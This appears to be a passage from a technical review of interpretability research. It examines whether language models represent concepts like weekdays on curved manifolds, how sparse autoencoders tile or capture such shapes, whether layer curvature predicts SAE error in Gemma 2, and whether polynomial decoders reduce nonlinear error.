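A smooth curve can be drawn through the averages for the seven weekdays even if the model doesn't use the space between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses that space, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

They first steered around the ring at constant speed. In layer 28, the output changed fairly smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. In layer 2, it changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each weekday and changing quickly in between. The steps in layer 2 appeared even with the earlier study's prompts. Layer 28 is close to the output, where changes to an activation translate fairly directly into changes in word probabilities, so smooth changes there may be weak evidence of how the model represents a day.

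Next they looked for something the model might store between the days. One candidate was the time of day, because Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found in Mistral 7B that "very early" moves a weekday towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

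The other candidate was uncertainty. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring, rather than around it, as the two days became equally likely. It moved along the line for one of the days until its distance from the centre had fallen by 21 to 27%. In natural text, most of the wide scatter in each day's activations came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. After the researchers removed that shift, seven clusters remained.

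If they are right, the best-known example of a curved feature may not be curved. Under the strict definition of Engels, Michaud and colleagues, seven spokes are reducible because each spoke is one-dimensional and only one applies at a time. An SAE could represent them without error using seven latents, with each latent's strength representing the model's confidence.

Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to weekdays, which are discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also note that much of the step pattern comes from the words for weekdays, and that nobody fully understands why models are less sensitive near some activations. They looked for the step pattern by steering in layers 2 and 28, not in layer 19, where Bhalla and colleagues found their shapes. Colour and the character count, which has 150 values, are now better candidates for true curves than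 weekdays.

### What it means to capture a curve

To describe how an SAE might represent such shapes, Bhalla and colleagues replace each direction in the usual sum with a point on a manifold:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf{f}_i(m_i).$$

Here $A$ is the small set of concepts active on one input, $m_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ maps that value to a point in activation space. If every shape is a ray from the origin, the equation reduces to the ordinary sum of directions. They use the equation to define what a good representation of a curve would be, and don't claim that language models follow it exactly.

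Let $q$ be the dimension of the subspace that contains the shape, which is 2 for a circle. An SAE captures the shape to precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S$ of at most $q$ latents such that

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S}h_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

for every point $\mathbf{x}$ on the shape. The same few latents then do all the work, and their strengths act as coordinates.

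Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can tile a shape without capturing it. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch, so the latents active in one region are almost all inactive in the next. For example, an SAE might cover a circle with eight latents, one active at a time. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the shape, but no small set covers the whole. An SAE might then use 20 latents for the circle, with five or six active at each point. Both shattering and dilution can give a low reconstruction error.

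SAE latents cannot have negative strengths, which makes the definition of capture stricter. Two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, which covers less than half of a circle around the origin. Even with ideal strengths, they would explain at most three-quarters of the circle's variance. Covering the whole circle takes at least three latents, one more than the definition allows. An SAE can meet the definition only for shapes that lie to one side of the origin and that $q$ latents can represent with positive strengths.

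### When low error implies capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that low error implies capture under certain conditions. The shape must lie in a $q$-dimensional subspace, and exactly $q$ of the dictionary's directions must span that subspace. The dictionary must also be incoherent, meaning that its directions overlap little. If $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two of them, ignoring its sign, the theorem requires

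$$\mu<\frac{1}{2q-1}.$$

If every point on the shape then has a reconstruction error of at most $\lambda$, an idealised sparse search over the dictionary captures the shape with error at most a constant times $\lambda$. The proof works because the directions overlap so little that no other small set of latents can substitute for the right one, so the search puts almost no weight on latents outside that set.

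The limit on $\mu$ is $1/3$ for a circle and $1/11$, or about 0.09, for a shape that needs six dimensions, such as the character count. Among 32,768 random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest overlap between any two would be about 0.09. The directions in trained dictionaries are much less spread out. Michaud and colleagues found that neighbouring directions in Gemma Scope are far more similar than random ones.

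The condition also rules out tiling by assumption. Any three directions in a plane include two with an overlap of at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit of $1/3$. In general, $q+1$ directions in $q$ dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least $1/q$, which exceeds $1/(2q-1)$ for $q \ge 2$. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries with no spare latents in the shape's subspace, and it doesn't explain why an SAE would learn such a dictionary.

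The theorem also assumes a better encoder than SAEs have. Its proof uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and recalculates all the strengths after each addition. This method can use negative strengths and has no amortisation gap. So the theorem doesn't justify inferring from a low FVU that a trained SAE has captured the model's curves.

### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data to see which regime SAEs end up in. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and flat disks, with six variants of each. They placed each of the 48 shapes in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same average size. Each vector was the sum of one point from each of four random shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these vectors, allowing between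 3 and 25 active latents.

To score how well an SAE captured a shape, they chose the few decoder directions that best explained the shape's true contribution, kept only those latents' activations, and measured the $R^2$ of the resulting reconstruction. The score peaked at about four active latents. SAEs with fewer shattered the shapes, sharing latents among unrelated ones, while those with many more diluted the shapes.

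A high score doesn't necessarily mean capture, though. The eight kinds of shape need 21 dimensions in total if a line segment takes one, so four random shapes need 10 or 11 on average. An SAE with four active latents has only one latent per shape, but it can still score well by tiling coarsely. In the earlier example of a circle with four latents, where only one is active at a time, keeping all four gives an $R^2$ of 0.82. Another of the researchers' measures, based on which latents are active together, separated the shapes most cleanly with roughly 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the number capture would require.

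The benchmark is also easier than a language model in that it has no superposition, which Bhalla and colleagues define as having more dimensions of features than of space. Its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, and 128 are available, although the random subspaces do overlap. SAEs still dilute shapes under these conditions, which suggests that a shortage of space isn't the cause.

### How SAEs divide up the shapes in Llama

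Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. The designs were ReLU with an $L_1$ penalty, JumpReLU, TopK and two variants of TopK. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and those with a set sparsity level used 64, 128 or 256 active latents. Of the 25 SAEs in their table, 24 explain between 84% and 89% of the variance, and one explains 96%. They analyzed only those above 85%.

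None of the SAE designs captured the shapes compactly. As the researchers allowed more latents for a concept, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the concept's subspace, then levelled off. Each latent reconstructed one region of the shape, and together they covered it. Bhalla and colleagues place these SAEs in the dilution regime.

SAE latents divide the weekday plane differently depending on the encoder. TopK latents split it by angle, while latents trained with an $L_1$ penalty split it along straight boundaries. Because the SAE's design determines part of this pattern, one can't infer the model's own categories from it.

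Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit of a year, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. These may have little to do with a helix. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, so a latent for the last digit may just be responding to that token. The digit and the decade are straight features, and their sum could look like a helix in a PCA plot.

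The researchers also compared different SAEs. The SAEs' decoder directions matched poorly, as did their latents' activations on random text, but the activations matched well on inputs from a single concept. The researchers conclude that different SAEs preserve the same shapes but divide them up differently. This would help explain why an SAE's latents change from one training run to the next, and perhaps why part of its error does too. However, any two SAEs that reconstruct well would show some agreement on prompts where only the temperature changes.

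### Finding the latents that belong together

If an SAE spreads a curve over many latents, researchers need a way to identify which latents belong together. Clustering by decoder direction, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues did, can miss groups because latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and latents on distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

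They set $s_i=1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, then fit

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i b_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether latents $i$ and $j$ are active together more or less often than expected given all the other latents. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest. If "Monday" and "office" latents are often active together only because both accompany a third latent for work schedules, they would be correlated, but their coupling would be near zero.

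The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a shape. Captured shapes have positive couplings, because the same latents are always active together. Shattered shapes have negative couplings, because one latent replaces another along the curve. Diluted shapes have a mix of both. Suppose 12 latents cover a circle, and each has positive couplings to the two nearest latents on each side and negative couplings to the other seven. Then 24 of the 66 pairs are positive and 42 are negative.

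An algorithm then looks for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, and a final check keeps the groups whose activations vary in only a few dimensions. To compare this with simpler methods, the researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of colour, day and temperature. The Ising couplings clearly separated the three concepts, and so did the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Decoder similarity did not separate them. A search for close decoder directions, like the one Michaud and colleagues ran on Gemma Scope, could therefore overlook many tiled curves, though the comparison covers only nine latents.

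The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, without any labels, from an SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of which are active at a time. It also found a group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the couplings less distinct.

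### How much error the curves could leave

These experiments found curved concepts mainly in what SAEs reconstruct. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the error lies in the concepts' subspaces, or split that error into linear and nonlinear parts. But we can still calculate how badly an SAE would have to reconstruct its curves for them to explain the nonlinear error.

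The nonlinear FVU that tiling causes is the share of the activation's variance that lies on curves, multiplied by the share of that variance lost as nonlinear error. For a circle with eight latents, one active at a time, the loss is 0.047. Even if such circles made up all the variance, the nonlinear FVU would be well below the 0.122 found in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With four latents per circle, the loss is 0.149, so the circles would have to make up 82% of the variance to reach 0.122. Simple curves with many latents each, like those that Bhalla and colleagues describe, cannot produce most of the nonlinear error on their own. Shapes that need dozens of dimensions could, but the shapes researchers have plotted so far need only a few.

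Curved features might also cause error in the reconstruction of other features. Michaud and colleagues' allocation model covers the latents that tiling takes from the rest of the dictionary. Dilution can also use up the limited number of latents that can be active on one token. Suppose an SAE with 64 active latents represents four curved concepts on some token, using six latents for each when two would do. That leaves 40 for everything else instead of 56. The features it drops may all be straight, in which case the resulting error would have no curved structure, even though curved concepts caused it.

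## Whether curved layers leave more error

If curved features cause SAE error, the error should be harder to remove in layers with more curvature. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher et al.) tested this on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that one measure of a layer's curvature strongly predicts how slowly the error falls as SAEs get wider. But straight features and noise can also raise this measure, so the correlation is weak evidence that the models use curved features.

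The claims in *The Geometric Wall* have become more cautious since its first version. The ICML 2026 listing still has an earlier abstract, which concludes that SAEs encounter a "geometry-dependent wall" rather than a resource limit. The revised paper adds comparisons with depth and an experiment on synthetic surfaces, and presents the evidence about the wall's height as suggestive.

### A scaling curve for every layer

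Zaher and colleagues measured the error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs on web text, 312 for the smaller model and 532 for the larger. For each token, they divided the squared error by the squared length of the activation. They then dropped the highest and lowest 5% of these values, so that a few tokens with unusual lengths wouldn't dominate, and averaged the rest. This measure resembles the FVU, but it is calculated without subtracting the mean activation, so the two can't be compared directly.

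Most layers share only two SAE widths: 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the smaller model, and 16,000 and 131,000 in the larger. Two widths can't show whether the error levels off, so the researchers fitted a surface with no constant term at each layer:

$$L=C\,k^{-b}\,n^{-\alpha(k)} .$$

Here $n$ is the width, $k$ is the number of active latents, and $C$ and $b$ are constants that differ between layers. The width exponent can vary with the number of active latents:

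$$\alpha(k)=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\log k .$$

Most of the analysis uses the exponent at $k=50$. At three layers of the smaller model, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.23, so an SAE four times as wide has 15% to 27% less error. In both models, the exponent starts high, dips in the middle layers and peaks again about five-sixths of the way through the layers.

At most layers, this exponent is in effect the slope of a line through two points. Calculating the slope directly gives a value within 0.01 of the fitted surface's, but this uses the same two widths, so it doesn't test whether a third width would lie on the line. The slopes seem precise, since the typical exponent changed by less than 0.005 when the researchers measured the error on Wikipedia articles instead of web text.

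### Four measures of a layer's shape

Zaher and colleagues described the shape of a layer by treating 50,000 of its activations as points on a surface and calculating four numbers from the distances between neighbouring points. They took these activations from different documents than they used to measure the error.

**Intrinsic dimension** is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the surface. The estimate compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$. If points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, then

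$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>t\right)=t^{-d}.$$

The median ratio of the distance to the second-nearest neighbour to the distance to the nearest is $2^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is 2 on a line but only 1.035 on a 20-dimensional surface, so the two distances become nearly equal as $d$ grows.

**Multi-scale curvature** measures how quickly the surface departs from a flat approximation. The researchers applied PCA to the 30 nearest neighbours of each point and again to the 200 nearest. Each time, they kept as many directions as the layer's typical intrinsic dimension and calculated the share of local variance those directions miss. The measure is the increase in this share from the small neighbourhood to the large one, or zero if there is no increase. Both shares are zero on a flat surface of the estimated dimension, and a curved surface bends further from the flat fit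 as the neighbourhood grows.

**Tangent variation** compares the flat fits at neighbouring points. It is 0 if they are parallel and 1 if they are perpendicular. **Heterogeneity** is the standard deviation of the local dimension estimates around each point. The statistical error of these estimates grows with the dimension, so heterogeneity should partly depend on intrinsic dimension even on a uniform surface.

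The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that the natural distance between two activations depends on how much the model's next-token predictions from them differ. All four measures use ordinary distance instead, and the researchers say they neither estimated nor validated the prediction-based distance.

### How well shape predicts the exponents

The researchers then regressed the width exponent on the logarithms of these measures, separately for each model. The table gives the share of the variation between layers that each regression explains, first on the layers used to fit it and then when predicting each layer from a fit to the others.

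| Predictor | 2B, fitted | 2B, one layer left out | 9B, fitted | 9B, one layer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Multi-scale curvature is the best single predictor in both models, and more curved layers have lower exponents. The relationship also transfers between models. A regression on curvature alone, fitted to the smaller model, explains 92% of the variation in the larger one, compared with 93% for a regression fitted to the larger model itself. A regression fitted to the larger model explains 97% of the variation in the smaller one, compared with 98% for the smaller model's own regression. This transfer is impressive, although both models belong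 to one family and both sets of SAEs come from the same team.

The fit is looser in the larger model, where all four measures together predict left-out layers less well than curvature alone. Zaher and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the measures. But most of the difference seems to come from the model's first two layers, where the wider SAE has more error than the narrower one at 50 active latents. Without these layers, and using the direct slope, the left-out score rises from 0.87 to 0.94 for curvature and from 0.81 to 0.98 for all four measures.

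### Ruling out depth

Neighbouring layers have almost the same exponents, with a correlation between each layer's exponent and the next one's of 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.99 in the larger. This makes leaving out one layer at a time an easy test, because any measure that changes smoothly with depth would do well on it.

The revised paper therefore includes a harder test. The researchers divided each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted each block from the other three, leaving out the layers directly next to it. They compared the measures of shape with curves that depend only on depth.

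| Predictor | 2B, fitted | 2B, blocks held out | 9B, fitted | 9B, blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A negative score means the predictions are worse than using the average exponent for every layer. The flexible curve in depth fits best when it is fitted to all the layers, but it predicts held-out blocks very poorly, while dimension and curvature together still predict them well. The measures of shape therefore contain information that a layer's position does not.

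This is good evidence against depth as the whole explanation, but the comparison gives the measures of shape an advantage. When the first or last block is left out of the fit, a polynomial in depth has to extrapolate, which polynomials do badly, whereas a property of the activations may still fall within the fitted range. The comparison also tests curvature only against functions of depth, so it can't show whether curvature would outperform other properties of a layer, such as how many features are active at once or how much dense noise the layer contains.

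Two further tests are less decisive. The researchers shifted the sequence of exponents along the layers by every possible amount, which keeps it smooth but breaks its alignment with the measures. The true alignment did better than every shifted one, but with so few layers the smallest possible $p$-values were 0.038 and 0.024. In the second test, neither shape nor the flexible curve in depth explained the variation left over by the other. But less than 4% of the variation remained in each case, and most of that was probably uncertainty in the slopes.

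### Synthetic surfaces with known curvature

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together across Gemma's layers, so Zaher and colleagues built surfaces on which they could set the two separately. Each point comes from $d$ random coordinates $\mathbf{z}$ between $-1$ and 1, through the formula

$$\mathbf{x}(\mathbf{z})=U\mathbf{z}+\frac{a}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{v}_j\cos(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{z}+\phi_j),\qquad m=256 .$$

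The first term is a flat $d$-dimensional sheet in a space of 128 dimensions. The second bends the sheet by adding waves in random directions, and the amplitude $a$ controls how strongly. They made 150 surfaces with between 4 and 16 dimensions, 13 of them exactly flat. For each of the 150, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total, using the same training rule at every width.

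They analysed the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. The table gives the share of the variation that each property explains.

| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

So dimension mostly determines how fast the error falls, and curvature matters more for how much error remains at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces with an error below 0.00002, but the error on the most gently curved surfaces was between 0.0006 and 0.004.

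These results show that curvature can cause SAE error even when the SAE has plenty of latents and training is the same at every width. But raising the amplitude also increases the share of variance in the waves, which on a ten-dimensional surface goes from roughly 1% at the lowest amplitude to nearly 80% at the highest. An SAE that reproduced only the flat sheet would leave far more error at high amplitudes, so some of the relationship between amplitude and error follows from how the surfaces were constructed.

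Each SAE also had only one surface to learn, which was present in every input. A language model combines many features that appear on different tokens, and an SAE trained on one has to divide its latents among them. The experiment does not show how much of Gemma's error comes from curvature.

It also complicates the result from Gemma. Curvature explains little of how fast the error falls on the synthetic surfaces, yet it is the best predictor of the exponent in Gemma. Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to error that does not shrink with width. If part of the error is constant, fitting a curve with no constant term makes the total error seem to fall more slowly. Curvature could then predict the exponent in Gemma because it raises this constant part.

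### The fitted floors at six layers

The researchers needed layers with SAEs of at least three widths to estimate the constant part, which they call the floor. Each model has three such layers, making six in all: 5, 12 and 19 in the smaller model and 9, 20 and 31 in the larger. (The paper mentions six layers per model in a few places, but its lists and results have three.) *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, also gives layers 5, 12 and 19 as the ones with a range of widths in the smaller model.

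At these layers, Zaher and colleagues fitted the same formula that the OpenAI team had used for GPT-4, a power law plus a constant error floor. In each model, the three layers rank in the same order by floor, intrinsic dimension and curvature. The order stays the same for other numbers of active latents. Layer 20 ranks first in the larger model, and Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error at this layer hardly changes with autoencoder width.

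Three layers can be ordered in six ways, so the orders would match by chance in both models about one time in 36. Dimension and curvature rank the layers identically, so the floors aren't evidence for one over the other. Any other property that ranks the layers in this order would fit equally well.

The fits from the smaller model support the idea that the floor causes the exponents to differ between layers. With a floor in the curve, the exponent of the shrinking part is almost the same at all three layers, between 0.38 and 0.40. Without a floor, the fitted exponent falls from 0.23 in the least curved layer to 0.12 in the most curved. These figures imply that the floor would make up about a third of the 16,000-latent SAE's error in the least curved layer and almost two-thirds in the most curved. But the layers also differ in dimension, which, based on the synthetic results, should have changed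 the exponent of the shrinking part.

The floors are also less certain than the exponents. In the larger model, layers 9 and 31 have only three widths each (16,000, 131,000 and about a million). For a given number of active latents $k$, the curve has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through three points that level off. The fit can be tested only because the parameters must also change smoothly with $k$.

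The widest SAEs are a particular problem because they had too little training. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and the SAEs with a million latents on 16 billion tokens. If the number of tokens needed grows with width as the OpenAI team found, the widest SAEs would have needed about 60 billion. More training would probably have reduced their error, so the curves may level off too early, making the estimated floors too high.

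Zaher and colleagues reply that the training schedule was the same at every layer, so it should not affect a comparison between layers. That would be true if too little training raised the error floor equally at every layer. But if high-dimensional layers take longer to learn, too little training would raise their floors the most and produce the same ordering of layers as curvature would.

Before fitting, the researchers removed 9% of the data points, mostly at the two largest widths. They dropped points where the error rose with width or began to fall faster, treating them as unreliable because both patterns contradict the curve they were fitting. But an error that falls faster at large widths is also evidence against a floor, so dropping such points makes a floor somewhat easier to find.

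They compared the curve with three alternatives, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The curve with a floor scored best at five of the six layers. One of the alternatives replaces the floor with a second power law. If this second power law falls so slowly that it looks constant, the curve with a floor scores better because it has fewer parameters. Its better score is therefore not evidence that the error would never go below the floor.

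### What a flat approximation leaves behind

An SAE with $k$ active latents can only produce points in a flat $k$-dimensional region. Under the proposed mechanism, a curved surface leaves a second-order residual because it departs from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance from the point of tangency.

A $d$-dimensional surface has $d$ tangent directions, and it can bend into at most $d(d+1)/2$ further ones, one for each product of two coordinates. If the SAE can activate enough latents to cover them all, it can reproduce the bend as well. That takes up to

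$$d+\frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

active latents, which is 27 for six dimensions and 230 for 20. Zaher and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 26 at the six layers, so 50 active latents could be too few. They argue that the residual then remains even when the dictionary is infinitely wide.

That last step does not follow. The residual depends on the distance from a point to the place where the flat approximation touches the surface, and a wider dictionary can have more such places. On a circle of radius 1 with $N$ evenly spaced tangent lines, the farthest point is at an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest one. The departure at an angle $\varphi$ is $1-\cos\varphi\approx\varphi^2/2$, and the mean squared error is about

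$$\frac{1}{20}\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\right)^4 .$$

This error is 0.0012 with eight lines and 0.00007 with 16. Doubling the number of lines cuts the error to a sixteenth. As with the tiled surfaces earlier, the error falls more slowly in higher dimensions but still approaches zero as lines are added.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers claim less. They call the error at the largest synthetic width a stand-in for the floor, not an estimate of the limit, and they do not claim that practical training gets close to a limit. The mechanism could plausibly explain why error falls slowly in curved layers, but not why it would stop falling.

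Even the slow predicted decline is hard to reconcile with the flat nonlinear error in layer 20. By the earlier estimates, a dictionary 64 times wider should reduce the squared error on a surface with 15 to 26 dimensions by 47% to 67% if the SAE has enough active latents to span the tangent plane, and by 27% to 43% if it uses one latent per point. Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, so the real decline could be slower. The SAE may also have used its extra latents elsewhere.

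### Curvature without curved features

The measures describe the whole cloud of activations in a layer, which combines everything the model represents there. Straight features can make this cloud look curved. Suppose a layer has two straight features in perpendicular directions that never occur together, so the activations lie along two lines that meet at a corner. Suppose also that a point on one line, at a distance of 1 from the corner, has 200 neighbours within a distance of 2.

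The point's 30 nearest neighbours are all on its own line, so one direction captures all of their variance. The 200 nearest include points on the other line, and the best single direction misses 17% of their variance. The multi-scale curvature at this point is therefore 0.17, although both features are straight and an SAE with two latents would reconstruct every activation exactly.

Something similar should happen in any layer with sparse features. Activations in a small neighbourhood mostly share the same active features, and a larger neighbourhood includes activations with different ones. A layer where more features are active at once would probably have a higher estimated dimension, and would also be harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of latents. A model with only straight features could therefore produce the observed correlation.

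Noise can have the same effect. Gaussian noise is flat, and Zaher and colleagues assign it a curvature of zero in their theoretical discussion. But its estimated curvature can be above zero, because 30 points can vary in at most 30 directions, while 200 points can vary in many more. For noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, the best 20 directions miss about 17% of the variance around a point among its 30 nearest neighbours and about 45% among its 200 nearest, which gives an estimated curvature of 0.28. A layer with more dense noise could therefore look more curved and also have a higher floor. The OpenAI team's original guess was that such noise contributed to the constant term.

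Even when the features are curved, the shape of the whole cloud is a poor guide to how many active latents an SAE needs. Suppose 20 independent circles are active at once, each in its own plane. Together they form a 20-dimensional surface, for which the formula above allows up to 230 active latents. But an SAE can reconstruct each circle separately and exactly with two active latents, so 40 are enough. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one concept at a time.

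Differences in how often features occur could also produce different exponents. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the error falls more slowly in a layer whose rare features carry more of the variance, whatever the shape of those features. Zaher and colleagues did not compare their measures with feature frequencies, which would be hard to estimate without relying on the SAEs.

They also analysed only the total error, although their introduction cites the near-constant nonlinear error in the middle layers as motivation. The total can't substitute for the nonlinear error. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted give the total FVU a width exponent of 0.103 between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The table shows how this exponent would change if one of the constant parts were smaller.

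| Layer | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| No remaining linear error | 0 | 0.122 | 0.134 |
| Half the nonlinear error | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.132 |

The last two layers would look almost identical in the study, although one has twice the nonlinear error of the other. Curvature could therefore predict the exponents well without being related to the nonlinear error.

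The study has no known independent replication or published critique. The researchers say that other model families, other SAE designs and more widths per layer remain to be tested. Regressing the nonlinear FVU on the same four measures would be more relevant to curved features. It needs no new training because the SAEs are public, and fitting a linear map to the error at each of the 68 layers takes little computation. To rule out straight features as the cause, one could also apply the measures to sums of SAE latents with matching sparsity and check how much curvature appears.

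## Whether dictionaries with nonlinear decoders remove the nonlinear error

An ordinary SAE can follow a curve only by combining straight directions or switching between them. If curvature causes the nonlinear error, a dictionary whose elements can bend should remove much of that error with the same number of latents, the same number active, and few extra weights. It should also do better than an ordinary SAE that uses those extra weights for more latents. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part makes up 39% to 56% of the error, so removing it would cut the total roughly in half. In the closest published test, which used other models and layers, the total error barely changed.

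### Adding products to the decoder

In that test, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but let the decoder multiply latents together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i h_i\mathbf{a}_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}h_ih_j\,\mathbf{p}_{ij}+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}h_ih_jh_k\,\mathbf{q}_{ijk}.$$

With $\lambda_2=\lambda_3=0$, this is an ordinary SAE. The products let two latents add a direction that neither has alone, such as one for Starbucks when "star" and "coffee" are both active. A single latent's squared and cubed terms make its contribution follow a curve instead of a ray as its activation grows.

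A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own direction. PolySAE therefore compresses the latents into a few weighted sums, $\mathbf{s}=U^\top\mathbf{h}$, and squares and cubes the sums. With 64 sums in GPT-2 small, the polynomial terms add about 690,000 weights, or 2.7%.

Squared terms help with some curves but not others. If a feature's values lie on the parabola $(t,t^2)$, with $t$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, one ordinary latent can reproduce $t$ but not $t^2$, which leaves 21% of the variance unexplained. One latent with a squared term reproduces every point exactly. But the error that the squared term removes is linear, because the missing coordinate $t^2$ is an entry of the activation.

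If an SAE's latents are evenly spaced around a circle and only the nearest one is active, adding a squared term to the decoder doesn't improve the reconstruction. When a point is at an angle $\varphi$ from the latent's direction, the latent's strength is $\cos\varphi$, whichever side the point is on. No function of that number can determine the side, so the best reconstruction lies along the latent's direction, where a linear decoder already puts it. If enough latents are active to identify the point's position, an ordinary SAE can reconstruct the circle too.

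These two examples show that a nonlinear decoder does not necessarily remove nonlinear error, though a polynomial decoder could still reduce it when a feature bends into directions that other features share.

### Reconstruction at equal width and sparsity

Koromilas and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs, one ordinary and one polynomial, using three designs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token, and Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from smaller parts of their dictionary. The table gives the mean squared error of the ordinary SAE, then the polynomial one.

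| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

The error rose in seven pairs, fell in three and was unchanged at the reported precision in two. All three reductions were in Matryoshka SAEs. On Gemma, the changes ranged from a 3% fall to a 6% rise. Koromilas and colleagues report only the total error in their main results, so the nonlinear part could have fallen. However, an almost equal rise in the linear part would have had to offset any large fall.

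This is evidence against the idea that a slightly more flexible decoder removes the nonlinear error, but weaker evidence against curved features. An ordinary SAE is a special case of PolySAE, so the best possible PolySAE can't have more error on its training data than the best ordinary SAE. Where the error rose, training probably failed to find the best solution. The compression also confines all the squared corrections in GPT-2 to 64 of its 768 dimensions, which is too few if many features bend in different directions. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 would have been a better test than layer 19, where Engels and colleagues saw nonlinear error decline somewhat with width.

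Adding weights alone did not reduce the error. On GPT-2, a version with nearly three times as many decoder weights had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for the compressed version and 0.55 for the compressed version when the columns of $U$ also had to be perpendicular. The polynomial terms changed what the latents represent. Classifiers that used a single latent to identify, for example, a text's topic or language improved by about 8% on average, but this doesn't show that the dictionary explains more of the activation.

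### Reconstructing products of the activation

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, changed the target as well. Their autoencoder reconstructs the matrix of all pairwise products of the activation's entries, $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top$. In the later version by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, each latent has a matrix $W_i$ instead of a direction:

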